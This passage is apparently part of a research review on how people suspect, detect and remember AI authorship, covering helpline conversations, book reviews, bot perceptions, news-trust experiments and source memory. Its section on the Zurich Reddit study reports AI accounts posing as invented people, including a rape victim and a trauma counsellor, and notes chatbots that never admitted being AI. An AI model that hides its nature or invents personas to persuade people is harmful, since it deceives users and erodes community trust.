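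Reassurance usually worked. In 975 of the conversations where a client suspected the counsellor of being an AI, the counsellor reassured the client, for example by denying it. The client then became less suspicious in 55% of cases and moved on in another 28%. In the other 182 conversations, the counsellor steered the client back to their problem without addressing the doubt. Only 48% of those clients moved on, while the rest kept asking, became frustrated or left.

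The difference is large, but Shah and colleagues did not assign the replies at random. Counsellors may have avoided the question more often when clients were already angry, or when the counsellors were too busy to reply properly. Reassurance is also easy to fake, since the chatbots that Gressel and colleagues questioned never admitted to being AI. The helpline clients who rightly believed their counsellors might have believed a chatbot just as readily.

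Some of the suspicions may also have been correct. Many conversations began with automated messages that gave disclaimers or asked about the client's problem. The helpline marked them as automated, but clients could still have thought the counsellor wrote them, and the analysis did not separate doubts about these messages from doubts about the counsellor. Since 39% of the suspicions came in the first quarter of a conversation, this could have affected many cases. Shah and colleagues also can't rule out that a few counsellors secretly used AI to draft replies, against the foundation's rules. If more counsellors did so over time, clients may have been noticing a real change. The researchers expect such cases to be rare, and with so few AI-written replies, most suspicions would still be wrong, for the same reason that most flagged accounts on the invented forum were human.

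If some helpers openly use AI, people could suspect the others of using it too. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PEERPEN*, let 15 people try a writing assistant for answering posts in online mental health communities, then interviewed them. Participants found it easier to reply with the assistant, but expected that if it became common, readers would doubt even replies written without it. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover". This is only a small group's prediction, but the helpline shows that such doubts can arise even where an organisation forbids AI.

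### Whose writing attracts accusations

Readers also use "AI-generated" as a complaint about writing they find dull. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship and flagged 38 reviews (4.4%). The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews, all concerning three titles), 5.7% for gardening, 5.4% for computer security and 0.8% for American history.

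At least two of the accusations were certainly false, because the books came out before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer wrote in 2024 that AI had generated most of a book published in 2018, and another complained in 2025 that a book from 2019 read as if the author had copied it from ChatGPT.

Dibia calls such isolated complaints ambient suspicion and contrasts them with corroborated suspicion, in which several reviewers of the same book independently point to concrete evidence. Reviewers of one herbal guide reported that the author did not exist and the photos showed the wrong plants. Reviewers of a colouring book noticed errors in its pictures, such as leaves growing out of a character's head. These readers may well have been right, and their reviews could help other customers avoid bad books. But of the 36 flagged reviews that actually made an accusation, only seven relied mainly on visible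 AI output or an author who could not be traced. Another seven gave no evidence, and 15 relied on prose style or shallow content.

Books that have to follow a formula seem especially likely to be suspected of being AI-written. All six accusations in computer security were about guides to certification exams, and four of the six were about the same guide. Such guides must follow the published exam objectives, much as helpline counsellors must follow safety scripts. Self-published books also attracted more suspicion than books from established publishers, but that may be justified if more self-published books contain AI text.

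The accusations had no visible effect on sales. Accused books had a median rank of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* averaged 4.1 stars even though half of its sampled critical reviews mentioned AI authorship. But Dibia studied only bestsellers, so the sample would have missed any books that failed because of such accusations.

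*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a professor accused of using AI to write emails, who attributed the accusation to being autistic and said other autistic people often had the same experience. It also describes an autistic student who was falsely accused by her professor and thought her "formulaic" style might resemble AI. These individual reports can't show how much more often autistic people face such accusations. But like the non-native speakers whose essays AI detectors mistook for AI writing, these writers can't easily avoid suspicion by being honest, because their natural style attracts it.

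People suspected of being AI don't always get a chance to reply. The Reddit threads collected for *RealityTest* (2026) include one by a user of the dating app Bumble whose match took him for an AI and stopped answering.

### Bots and political opponents

On social media, people suspected one another of being bots well before language models could hold a conversation. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 964 Americans what share of social media accounts were bots, meaning accounts run at least partly by software. Their average estimate was 31.9%. Participants then judged whether 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, belonged to bots or people, without learning whether they were right. Afterwards, their average estimate rose to 37.8%.

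For comparison, Twitter had put false or spam accounts at 5%, Elon Musk had suggested 20%, and an academic estimate from 2017 put automated accounts at 9% to 15%. Yan and colleagues' conclusion that people overestimate bots is plausible, but the comparison is rough, because the estimates count different things and participants were judging social media as a whole. Unless participants realised that the researchers had chosen the mixture, seeing ten bot-like profiles out of 20 gave them some reason to raise their estimate of 32% after the task. The study had no control group, so answering the same question twice may also have contributed to the increase.

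The task also lowered participants' confidence in their ability to recognise bots, from 4.8 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Both before and after the task, they thought bots influenced other people more than themselves. Among the 656 participants in the second experiment, support for much stricter rules on bots rose from 27% to 39%. Yan and colleagues warn that making people aware of bots could add to a culture of distrust, but the experiment did not measure whether participants then distrusted real users more.

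An estimate of 32% applies to accounts in general, but people suspect some accounts more than others. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), a Ukrainian press report from October 2026, draws on this research to explain why people dismiss political opponents as bots. The report responds to an unconfirmed story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the outlet that such a story supports the comforting belief that one's political opponents are not real.

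The 2023 experiments did not test this idea, and Yan and colleagues cite earlier work for it. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a history of bot accusations on Twitter, describes that work by Wischnewski and colleagues. They proposed that people are more likely to think an account is a bot if they disagree with its politics. They also suggested that some experienced users may call an opponent a bot just as an insult. An accusation in a political argument may therefore reflect the accuser's opinion of the message more than any doubt that a person wrote it.

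Records from Botometer, a tool that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be a bot, are better evidence of sincere suspicion, because people who use it presumably want an answer. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) reports that people mainly checked ordinary, long-established accounts that posted about politics in English. They showed less interest in new accounts or those of prominent people. The checked accounts were more likely than comparable ones to go silent afterward. Many may have been bots that Twitter removed, but harassment may also have driven some real users away.

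People now also try to work out whether images, videos and texts came from AI. In *The rise of AI suspicion*, De Vos (2026) interviews the computer scientist Jaron Mink, whose team analysed more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments from two Reddit communities that do this.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

In one well-known case, people did not suspect accounts that were AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

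*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the system used language models to write sixteen possible replies to each post and another model to compare them, then posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the reader's earlier posts. Individual accounts reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas.

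Jaidka and Ahmed also analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released. The AI claimed an identity in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%, like dan_h's story about his refund. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the invented characters, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

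The researchers' draft paper, as quoted by Future Humanism, says that forum users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. In more than a thousand helpline conversations, clients openly suspected human counsellors of being AI. The two settings differ too much to compare directly, since a client in distress has more reason to ask than someone reading a single comment. But together they show that how much people in a community suspect AI can be a very poor guide to how much AI is there.

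The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the experiment had harmed the forum. She asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose without that trust.

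Retraction Watch found that trust was a theme in some of the roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement, but nobody had measured members' trust before and after the announcement. The Pursuit commentary *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* suggests that users may also have begun to wonder whether universities were manipulating them, which would be a loss of trust in researchers as well as in other users.

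Readers who commented on Retraction Watch's article disagreed about what the experiment had damaged. One thought that any trust it broke had been misplaced. Another wrote that if AI became common in such discussions, "I at least would become unpersuadable", which would amount to blanket distrust. A third was sure that the members of a small Reddit group about an old video game were human, because he or she knew many of them well, but was disgusted by other parts of Reddit. That reader's trust varied with how well they knew a community, much as Mercier would expect.

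The forum's deltas could help show which reaction was more common. If members had become suspicious of everyone, they should have awarded fewer deltas to both newcomers and members with a long record after April 2025. If they had become more selective, only newcomers should have received fewer.

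## Whether warnings about AI fakes lower trust in everything

Learning about convincing AI fakes makes people say they trust the news less, and it may make them reject more of what they read, true or false. But these effects are small, and experiments so far do not show distrust spreading to everything. In the one experiment that followed people's behaviour for months, readers turned more to a newspaper they already trusted. Most of this evidence concerns news and images, not conversation partners, so it applies only indirectly to a tenant wondering about dan_h.

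General distrust should show up in surveys, and it should also lead people to judge more items fake, whether or not they are, without getting better at telling real from fake (a shift in response bias without a gain in sensitivity). A survey that only measures trust in the news can't show this change in judgement.

### Warnings about fakes

People who judge news in experiments already tend to be a little too suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined the results of 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. The first figure corresponds roughly to sensitivity and the second to response bias.

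This need not contradict Levine's truth-default theory, because asking whether a headline is true is itself a trigger for doubt.

Researchers worried about the side effects of warnings before ChatGPT appeared. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, asked whether voters who hear about deepfakes (realistic fake videos of public figures) come to distrust all political videos. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect* (2023) describes an experiment on misinformation in general, in which 1,305 people rated the credibility of accurate news. Some first saw misinformation, a correction, a warning about misinformation or advice on reading the news. The results suggest that warnings can make people doubt accurate news. But ratings of accurate news alone can't show whether people have become more suspicious of everything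 or worse at telling true from false.

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that used a warning about generative AI and measured both sensitivity and response bias. The experiment, run in November 2023, divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make a fake news story about a court convicting Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about AI art, which included a poem about a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, each with a headline and a picture, and said whether the event had happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and made with AI.

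Most people who watched the disinformation video said that it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore". Their answers changed much less than these reactions suggest. Their odds of calling an item fake were 1.16 times those of the group without a video, a difference of about four percentage points. The increase was similar for genuine and false items. The video gave no tips on spotting fakes and did not help people do so, as their sensitivity to the difference between genuine and false items was 0.14 after the video and 0.12 without one.

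Response bias (c) was 0.07 without a video, 0.19 after the art video and 0.22 after the disinformation video. If positive values mean a readiness to reject, people were readier to reject after either video, but these differences could be due to chance. The difference in odds was statistically significant only in an analysis that treated each person's eight answers as independent, which can make a small effect look more certain than it is. People already familiar with generative AI were less likely than others to call news fake. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but this result is no sign that knowing about AI makes people suspicious of everything.

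Even a small shift towards rejecting news can do more harm than good when false news is rare. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect* cites estimates that false information makes up less than 1% of people's news diets. Suppose ten of 1,000 items are false, and a warning makes a reader reject four percentage points more of both the true and the false items. The reader then rejects about 40 more true items but, on average, less than one more false item. The estimates are from 2019 and 2020, and AI may have raised the share of false news since. But if rejecting a true item is as bad as accepting a false one, the warning would do more good than harm only if more than half of all items were false.

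Other attempts to fight misinformation have had similar side effects. A study led by the political scientist Emma Hoes found that both traditional and redesigned methods of countering false claims made people more skeptical of legitimate information, according to the University of Zurich.

However, the effect depends on what people are told. In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust*, an experiment with 3,919 Americans, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) found that tips promoting reliable news made people better at telling true news from false and raised their trust in traditional media. So telling people about fakes doesn't have to make them distrust everything, especially if they also learn what they can rely on.

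### Seeing more false news

Seeing many false claims might also make people distrustful, even if no one warns them. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested this with 2,735 people in the United States. Each participant rated the accuracy of about 18 headlines, of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false, depending on the group. The experiments concerned false news in general, not AI.

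Seeing a higher share of false headlines lowered participants' reported trust in the news. But they did not rate the headlines as less accurate overall, and they were no better or worse at telling true from false, though they became more overconfident in their ability to do so.

The result for response bias is the least certain. In a 2023 preprint about the same experiments, Altay and colleagues reported that people who saw more false headlines more often mistook true news for false. The preprint's title ended with "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment", whereas the published paper's title ends with "Fuels Overconfidence". In both versions, the ability to tell true from false did not change.

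*The news we use*, a review of the headlines that psychologists use in such experiments, reports that Orchinik and colleagues found a clearer effect on judgements. Their participants saw either 80% true and 20% false headlines or the reverse. Those who saw mostly false headlines rejected true ones more often, and those who saw mostly true headlines accepted false ones more often.

Greater distrust can be reasonable. If four out of five headlines in a feed are false, a reader who is unsure about one should usually reject it. The "Adaptive-Lie-Detector" theory predicts the same. The danger is that people will apply the same distrust where fewer headlines are false. Participants in the experiments by Altay and colleagues had little reason to trust the news less afterwards, because the researchers had chosen the share of false headlines, so it was not evidence of how often real newspapers are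 wrong.

The tenant could make the same mistake after learning that bots wrote half the replies on one forum. It would be reasonable to trust that forum less, but not to conclude that half the people on a neighbourhood mailing list are bots too.

### Less trust but more visits to a newspaper

The best evidence about what people do when they trust the news less comes from the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two short quizzes, assigned at random. In one, readers saw three pairs of pictures and tried to say which had been made with AI. In the other, they saw similar pairs of real pictures and guessed which countries they showed. Campante and colleagues, one of whom works for the newspaper, designed the first quiz to show readers how hard it is to recognise AI images. Readers who took it got 28% of the answers right, close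 to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Those who took the country quiz got 88% right.

The AI quiz raised readers' worry about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news by 0.1. Campante and colleagues later reported the results for each outlet on a scale from 0 to 3. The table shows the average trust among readers who took the country quiz and how much lower it was among those who took the AI quiz.

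| Outlet | Trust after country quiz | Difference after AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.02 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.02 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.03 |

Trust fell for every outlet, including the newspaper that had given readers the quiz, but the drops were tiny compared with the differences between outlets. Readers still trusted the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* more than three times as much as *Bild*, so they showed no sign of starting to treat good and bad sources alike.

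The researchers could also link about 6,000 participants to records of their visits and subscriptions. In the three days after the quiz, readers who had taken the AI version visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the others. The difference then shrank, and two weeks later it was too small to distinguish from chance. After five months, the AI quiz had raised the share who were still subscribers by 1.1%. Because few subscribers cancel within five months, this meant about a third fewer cancellations, a drop from roughly 4% of subscribers to 3%. The experiment's entry in an economics registry, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), had already listed browsing and subscriptions as outcomes to track.

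This looks like selective reliance. Readers made more use of a source they considered good, though they trusted it slightly less. The researchers' model predicts this pattern when fakes make the alternatives worse. If the quiz had made readers give up on the news, they should have visited less and cancelled more.

Some details support this explanation. Visits increased mainly among readers who had found the quiz hard, although these readers may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the quiz. Visits to sports articles, where readers presumably worry less about fakes, did not increase. Readers also didn't click on more articles about AI, so the quiz had not simply made them curious about the subject.

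But the researchers tracked only visits to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Worried readers may have read more news everywhere, including on less trustworthy sites. The quiz may also have advertised the newspaper by showing readers that its journalists knew which pictures were real. Readers did not judge whether any news was true after the quiz, so the experiment measured stated trust and behaviour, not sensitivity or response bias.

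The participants were also unusual, since about 94% were subscribers and their trust in the paper was already close to the maximum. The increase in visits came from frequent readers, while occasional readers did not change their habits. The experiment therefore shows that people who have a trusted source may turn to it when they become worried about fakes. It provides little evidence about people who trust no newspaper, who are the most likely to end up distrusting everything.

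The fall in trust did not seem to last. In a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, those who had taken the AI quiz were no more worried about misinformation than the others and trusted the news just as much. But one quiz is a mild intervention, and trust might not recover as easily in people who hear about AI fakes every week.

### Lower trust in AI, but the same influence

A warning can also lower people's general trust in AI without making them resist what a particular AI tells them. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with a total of 1,223 American adults. They used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit everyone. They chose this topic because most people have heard of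 it but don't know it well or have firm views about it.

In the first experiment, 603 participants read either this article or an unrelated one about a retiring radio host. Some thought a person called Alex Kennedy had written the economics article, while others knew ChatGPT had. One group first read an "inoculation", a short text explaining that AI repeats human biases and sometimes invents facts. Another group saw ChatGPT's usual notice that it can make mistakes. Participants then said how much they agreed with claims about trickle-down economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

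The inoculation lowered trust in AI-generated information, but people who had read it agreed with the article's claims about as much as those who had not. ChatGPT's notice affected neither trust nor agreement. Whether people thought Alex Kennedy or ChatGPT had written the article also made no significant difference.

In their second experiment, with 620 participants, Spearing and colleagues made the article more misleading by having it cite invented experts and statistics, including a professor who had supposedly shown that tax incentives for technology start-ups increased innovation by 30%. The inoculation warned that AI can make up such evidence. It again lowered trust in AI, but its effect on agreement with the article was not statistically significant. A short correction after the article did reduce agreement. The article no longer had a detectable influence on participants who received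 both the inoculation and the correction.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the inoculated readers did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the arguments. They may have distrusted AI in general but seen nothing wrong with this article. In the correction, they saw that the evidence was largely incorrect and read common criticisms of the theory.

The inoculation may still have had a small effect in the second experiment. Agreement was a quarter of a standard deviation lower, a difference that an experiment of this size can easily fail to confirm. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* reports a clearer effect in an experiment where 400 people read a misleading AI-generated article about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A similar explanation of how AI can mislead reduced trust in AI and the article's influence, and worked better when combined with an educational activity.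 Even with the activity, the article influenced what people believed.

These experiments measured stated trust and agreement with misleading claims, but not sensitivity or response bias. To measure those, the researchers would also have had to show people an accurate AI article. An inoculation that makes people reject misleading AI articles may make them reject accurate ones just as often.

The results suggest that a general warning about AI would give the tenant poor protection against a particular piece of bad advice. A tenant who distrusts AI but knows no tenancy law may still find dan_h's explanation convincing. Participants who received the inoculation even had an advantage over the tenant, because they knew the article came from ChatGPT.

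### Judging by the source

People who can no longer trust how something looks or sounds can still consider where it came from. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* describes 90 interviews in 2024 with 45 people in Mexico, the United States and the United Kingdom who regularly followed the news online. They were worried about AI fakes but did not describe a general collapse of trust. They said they judged news by its context, the reputation of its source and how it had reached them. They placed extra value on a known origin, which the study calls a "provenance premium", and gave less weight to how realistic a picture or recording seemed.

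The study suggests that people may be returning to an older way of judging evidence. For 150 to 200 years, photographs and recordings seemed to prove that something had happened, whoever presented them. Before that, people had to rely more on the person or institution that told them about it. If AI ends this period, they may have to do so again.

Interviews can show how people think about fakes, but they don't test whether people's methods for judging them work. This study did not measure sensitivity or response bias, and its 45 participants, who follow the news online, do not represent the populations of the three countries. Participants may also have described themselves as more careful than they are, but they did admit that AI could fool them, though they thought it more likely to fool others. They also said that checking sources took effort and did not always work. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*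 experiment adds some evidence that people behave as these participants described, at least when they already have a source they trust.

The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris gives a reason to expect this response in *Video on demand* (2021). He argues that fears of deepfakes destroying knowledge are exaggerated, because a video's value as evidence depends on its source as well as its content. Viewers may reject a perfectly realistic video from a dubious website but believe a blurry one from a broadcaster they trust. Deepfakes make realism less informative, but viewers still have reasons to trust some sources more than others, and those who trust the right sources can still learn from video.

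The argument counters the fear that once anyone can fake a video, no video can prove anything, but it doesn't show that people trust the right sources. If they trust a dishonest one, its deepfakes may convince them even more easily. Harris also thinks deepfakes can do harm without deceiving anyone. A viewer who knows that a video of a politician is fake may still come to associate the politician with what it showed.

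An experiment with an earlier generation of deepfakes gives some support to the view that video is not a special threat. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, fake videos convinced more than 40% of a representative sample of Americans that a political scandal had happened, but the same false story was equally convincing as a headline or an audio recording. The experiment measured only whether people believed something false, so it can't separate sensitivity from response bias. It also shows that Harris's argument is only partly reassuring, because the written version deceived many people too.

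### From news to conversation partners

Harris's argument, like Mercier's, applies less to the tenant, because the source itself is in doubt and nobody has vouched for dan_h.

This could make distrust more damaging on the forum than among the newspaper's readers, who already had a better source to turn to when they became worried. A person who relies on strangers for advice may have no other source and may stop asking altogether, much as, in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, many players without labels stopped investing.

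Warnings may also have a larger effect in conversation than in the headline experiments. Participants in those experiments had to judge whether each item was true, so even those who received no warning were already thinking about accuracy. In an ordinary chat, a warning may be the first thing that makes people consider the possibility of AI, as it seems to have been for Zhu and Molnar's readers. But repeated warnings might add little once people always have that possibility in mind.

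The closest experiments on suspicion between people fit what Levine reports. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* cites work in which researchers made people suspicious of whoever sent them messages. These people caught more false messages but also doubted more true ones. News readers can limit this damage by going to a newspaper with a good record, but a real former tenant posting on an anonymous forum may have no record to show.

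## Whether people remember that an AI was the source

People seem to remember what they read much better than whether an AI or a person wrote it. So a label on dan_h's account might help the tenant while reading his reply, but do little a month later, when the tenant writes to the landlord and remembers only that deposits are due back within thirty days.

In the invented forum, people are right 90% of the time and AIs 40%. The tenant's Brier score is 0.12 with accurate labels in view and 0.16 without them. If the tenant later remembers the kind of speaker for only half of the claims, and gives the rest the average trust of 0.80, the score is 0.14. If the tenant remembers it for only one claim in ten, the score is 0.156, and nine tenths of the benefit of the labels is lost.

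Forgetting the source does less harm if the tenant decides what to believe while reading. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* explains that people tend to give more weight to sources they consider reliable when they form a belief, but don't always store the source with the belief. A tenant who rejected a claim at once, and remembers rejecting it, no longer needs to know who made it.

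The source matters again if the tenant left the question open, or later hears that the forum's AIs had the deadline wrong and wants to know which beliefs to correct. The tenant also needs to remember the source to learn how reliable people and AIs each are. Someone who remembers an AI's bad tip as a person's will trust people less, much as players in the partner-selection games blamed one kind of partner for what the other kind had done.

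### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the standard account of source monitoring, which means working out where a memory came from. In this framework, a memory usually has no label that gives its source, so people infer the source from what the memory contains. They use perceptual details such as a voice or a colour, the time and place, and traces of their own mental effort. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, a person who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

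Remembering the effort of thinking helps people separate their own thoughts from what they heard, but they sometimes still confuse the two. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia article, also called *Source Monitoring*, describes a 1973 experiment in which people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor. They often remembered hearing that he had broken it, because they had drawn that conclusion themselves and later mistook it for part of the sentence.

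People usually judge quickly where they learned something, and check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. According to Johnson and Mitchell, errors are more common when people were distracted while taking in the information, when they have to answer in a hurry, and when the possible sources are similar.

Replies on a forum appear in the same typeface on the same screen, and none has an audible voice. If an AI's reply also reads like a person's, the tenant's memories of the two will have nearly the same features, and a small label may be the only difference. This resemblance is the main difficulty with an AI that writes like a person. The framework therefore implies that if people find it hard to recognise an AI while reading its reply, they will also find it hard to remember that the reply came from an AI, even if it was labelled.

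When people can't tell from the memory itself where a statement came from, they choose a plausible source. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Such guesses are often right if people's expectations are accurate, but Jakesch and colleagues found that readers' ideas about how AI writes are often wrong. The tenant might remember the story about the refund as coming from a person simply because AIs don't rent flats.

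### The "Who said what?" experiments

Psychologists can test whether people sort speakers into categories without being asked to. In a method Shelley Taylor and colleagues introduced in 1978, participants see statements from several sources and later have to say who made each one. Their mistakes show whether they remember a speaker's category, because someone who has forgotten the speaker but remembers that it was a woman will confuse her only with other women. Researchers have used the method for categories such as gender and age.

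Suppose the tenant has read 60 pieces of advice, ten from each of six labelled accounts, three run by AIs and three by people. The tenant no longer remembers which account any of it came from and has to guess. The table shows the guesses to expect on average.

| What the tenant remembers | Right account | Wrong account of the same kind | Wrong account of the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 10 | 20 | 30 |
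| The kind of account for half of the advice | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| The kind of account for all of the advice | 20 | 40 | 0 |

A tenant who remembers nothing will confuse an account with one of the other kind more often than with one of the same kind, because there are three accounts of the other kind and only two others of the same kind. As tenants get better at remembering each account's kind, mistakes between the two kinds disappear.

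Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, applied this method to AI. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and gave them short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three with human-written content, like Wikipedia. Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. After an unrelated task, they took a surprise test with the 84 statements and 42 new ones mixed together. For each statement, they had to say whether it was new and, if not, which site it had come from.

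People can give the same wrong answer for different reasons, so counting mistakes doesn't show what they remembered. Suppose a participant saw on ChatGPT that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts and later answers "Gemini". The participant may have remembered that the source was an AI or may have guessed. Metzger and colleagues separated these possibilities with a multinomial model, which sets out the steps that could lead to each answer. A participant may or may not recognise the statement. One who does may remember the site, only whether its content was AI-written, or neither, and must guess the rest. The researchers estimated the probabilities of these steps by finding the values that best reproduce everyone's answers.

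Participants had a 0.79 probability of recognising a statement, so they had paid attention to what they read. But the probability of remembering which site it came from was only 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones. When they had forgotten the site, the probability of remembering whether the source was AI or human was 0.00 for AI content and 0.12 for human content. When they remembered neither, they guessed "AI" about half the time.

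These results don't show that people remember human sources better than AI ones. The figure for human content was reliably above zero and the figure for AI was not, but both estimates are imprecise, and the true value for AI could also be about 0.12. A more serious limitation, which Metzger and colleagues acknowledge, is that participants may have ignored the sources altogether. They had little reason to care which site a piece of trivia came from. The researchers plan a follow-up in the United States with more prominent sources, to see whether people then remember if a source was human or AI.

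In Nadarevic and Bell's experiment on advertising claims, participants remembered "true" and "false" badges much better than the pub-quiz participants remembered AI authorship. This may be because the badges appeared with the claims and told people directly what to believe, whereas a reader has to decide what AI authorship implies about a claim. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Metzger and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with less trust in others monitored sources more strictly, so readers who are wary of AI may remember AI authorship better than most.

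### Remembering one's own work with AI

People can also forget that an AI was involved in something they made themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people in Britain and the United States to think of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each idea. The participants had to use text from a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and they worked alone on the rest.

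About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the sentence had each come from them or from the AI. Fewer than 10% had guessed that this part of the study would test their memory. The table shows how often participants answered correctly, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

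| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |

Participants were least accurate about the source when they had written a sentence about an AI's idea. They were right in only 37.7% of cases and usually claimed the idea as their own. Guessing would have made them right half the time, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the errors.

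The source monitoring framework can explain this. The test showed participants the sentence but not the original idea, so they had to infer where the idea came from. Putting an AI's idea into words takes thought, and people later treat traces of that thought as a sign that the idea was theirs. Zindulka and colleagues likewise suggest that working on an idea made it feel like the participant's own. When the AI had written the sentence, participants sometimes made the reverse mistake and credited the AI with their own idea.

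People who infer an idea's source from the sentence will be right whenever both came from the same source, so the high figures for unmixed work may partly reflect correct inferences rather than memory. Zindulka and colleagues tried to separate memory from guessing with their own multinomial model. It estimated that when participants recognised an item, they truly remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences. These estimates may still count some recognition of style as memory, because 58% of participants said that tone, grammar or length had sometimes helped them decide.

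Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence about the idea's source was 85 when they had done everything themselves and 80 when they had written about an AI's idea. When the idea was the AI's, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

This experiment tested people's memory of their own work with a chatbot they knew they were using, not of what a stranger told them. Remembering whether advice came from a person or an AI could be harder, because neither source is the listener, who therefore can't use memories of their own effort to tell the two apart. But the tenant may still make the most common mistake in the experiment. After putting dan_h's advice about wear and tear into a letter to the landlord, the tenant may come to believe they always knew it. They would then have no reason to wonder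 whether it came from an AI.

### The sleeper effect

A message that people at first discount can gain influence later. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Carl Hovland and colleagues found the first evidence for it when they studied films that the US Army showed its soldiers during the Second World War. One film had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers suspected that the soldiers had forgotten the source faster than the message.

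Later work changed this explanation. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes a 1951 study in which most participants could still name the source of a message when asked. Hovland and his coauthor Walter Weiss concluded that the link between source and message had weakened, so people thought of the arguments without thinking of who had made them.

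The effect was so hard to reproduce that some reviewers recommended giving up on it. Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments to find out when it occurs. They found it reliably when people noted the important arguments, learned only afterwards why they should doubt the message, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the source was. In one experiment, people read a text against a four-day working week and a note that undermined the text. Over six weeks, agreement with the text rose by 0.30 standard deviations among people who read the note last and fell slightly among those who read it first.

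Pratkanis and colleagues think the message and the note act like two opposing messages. If they are about equally strong at first and the reader doesn't connect them well in memory, the note's influence fades faster than the message's, and the message begins to persuade the reader.

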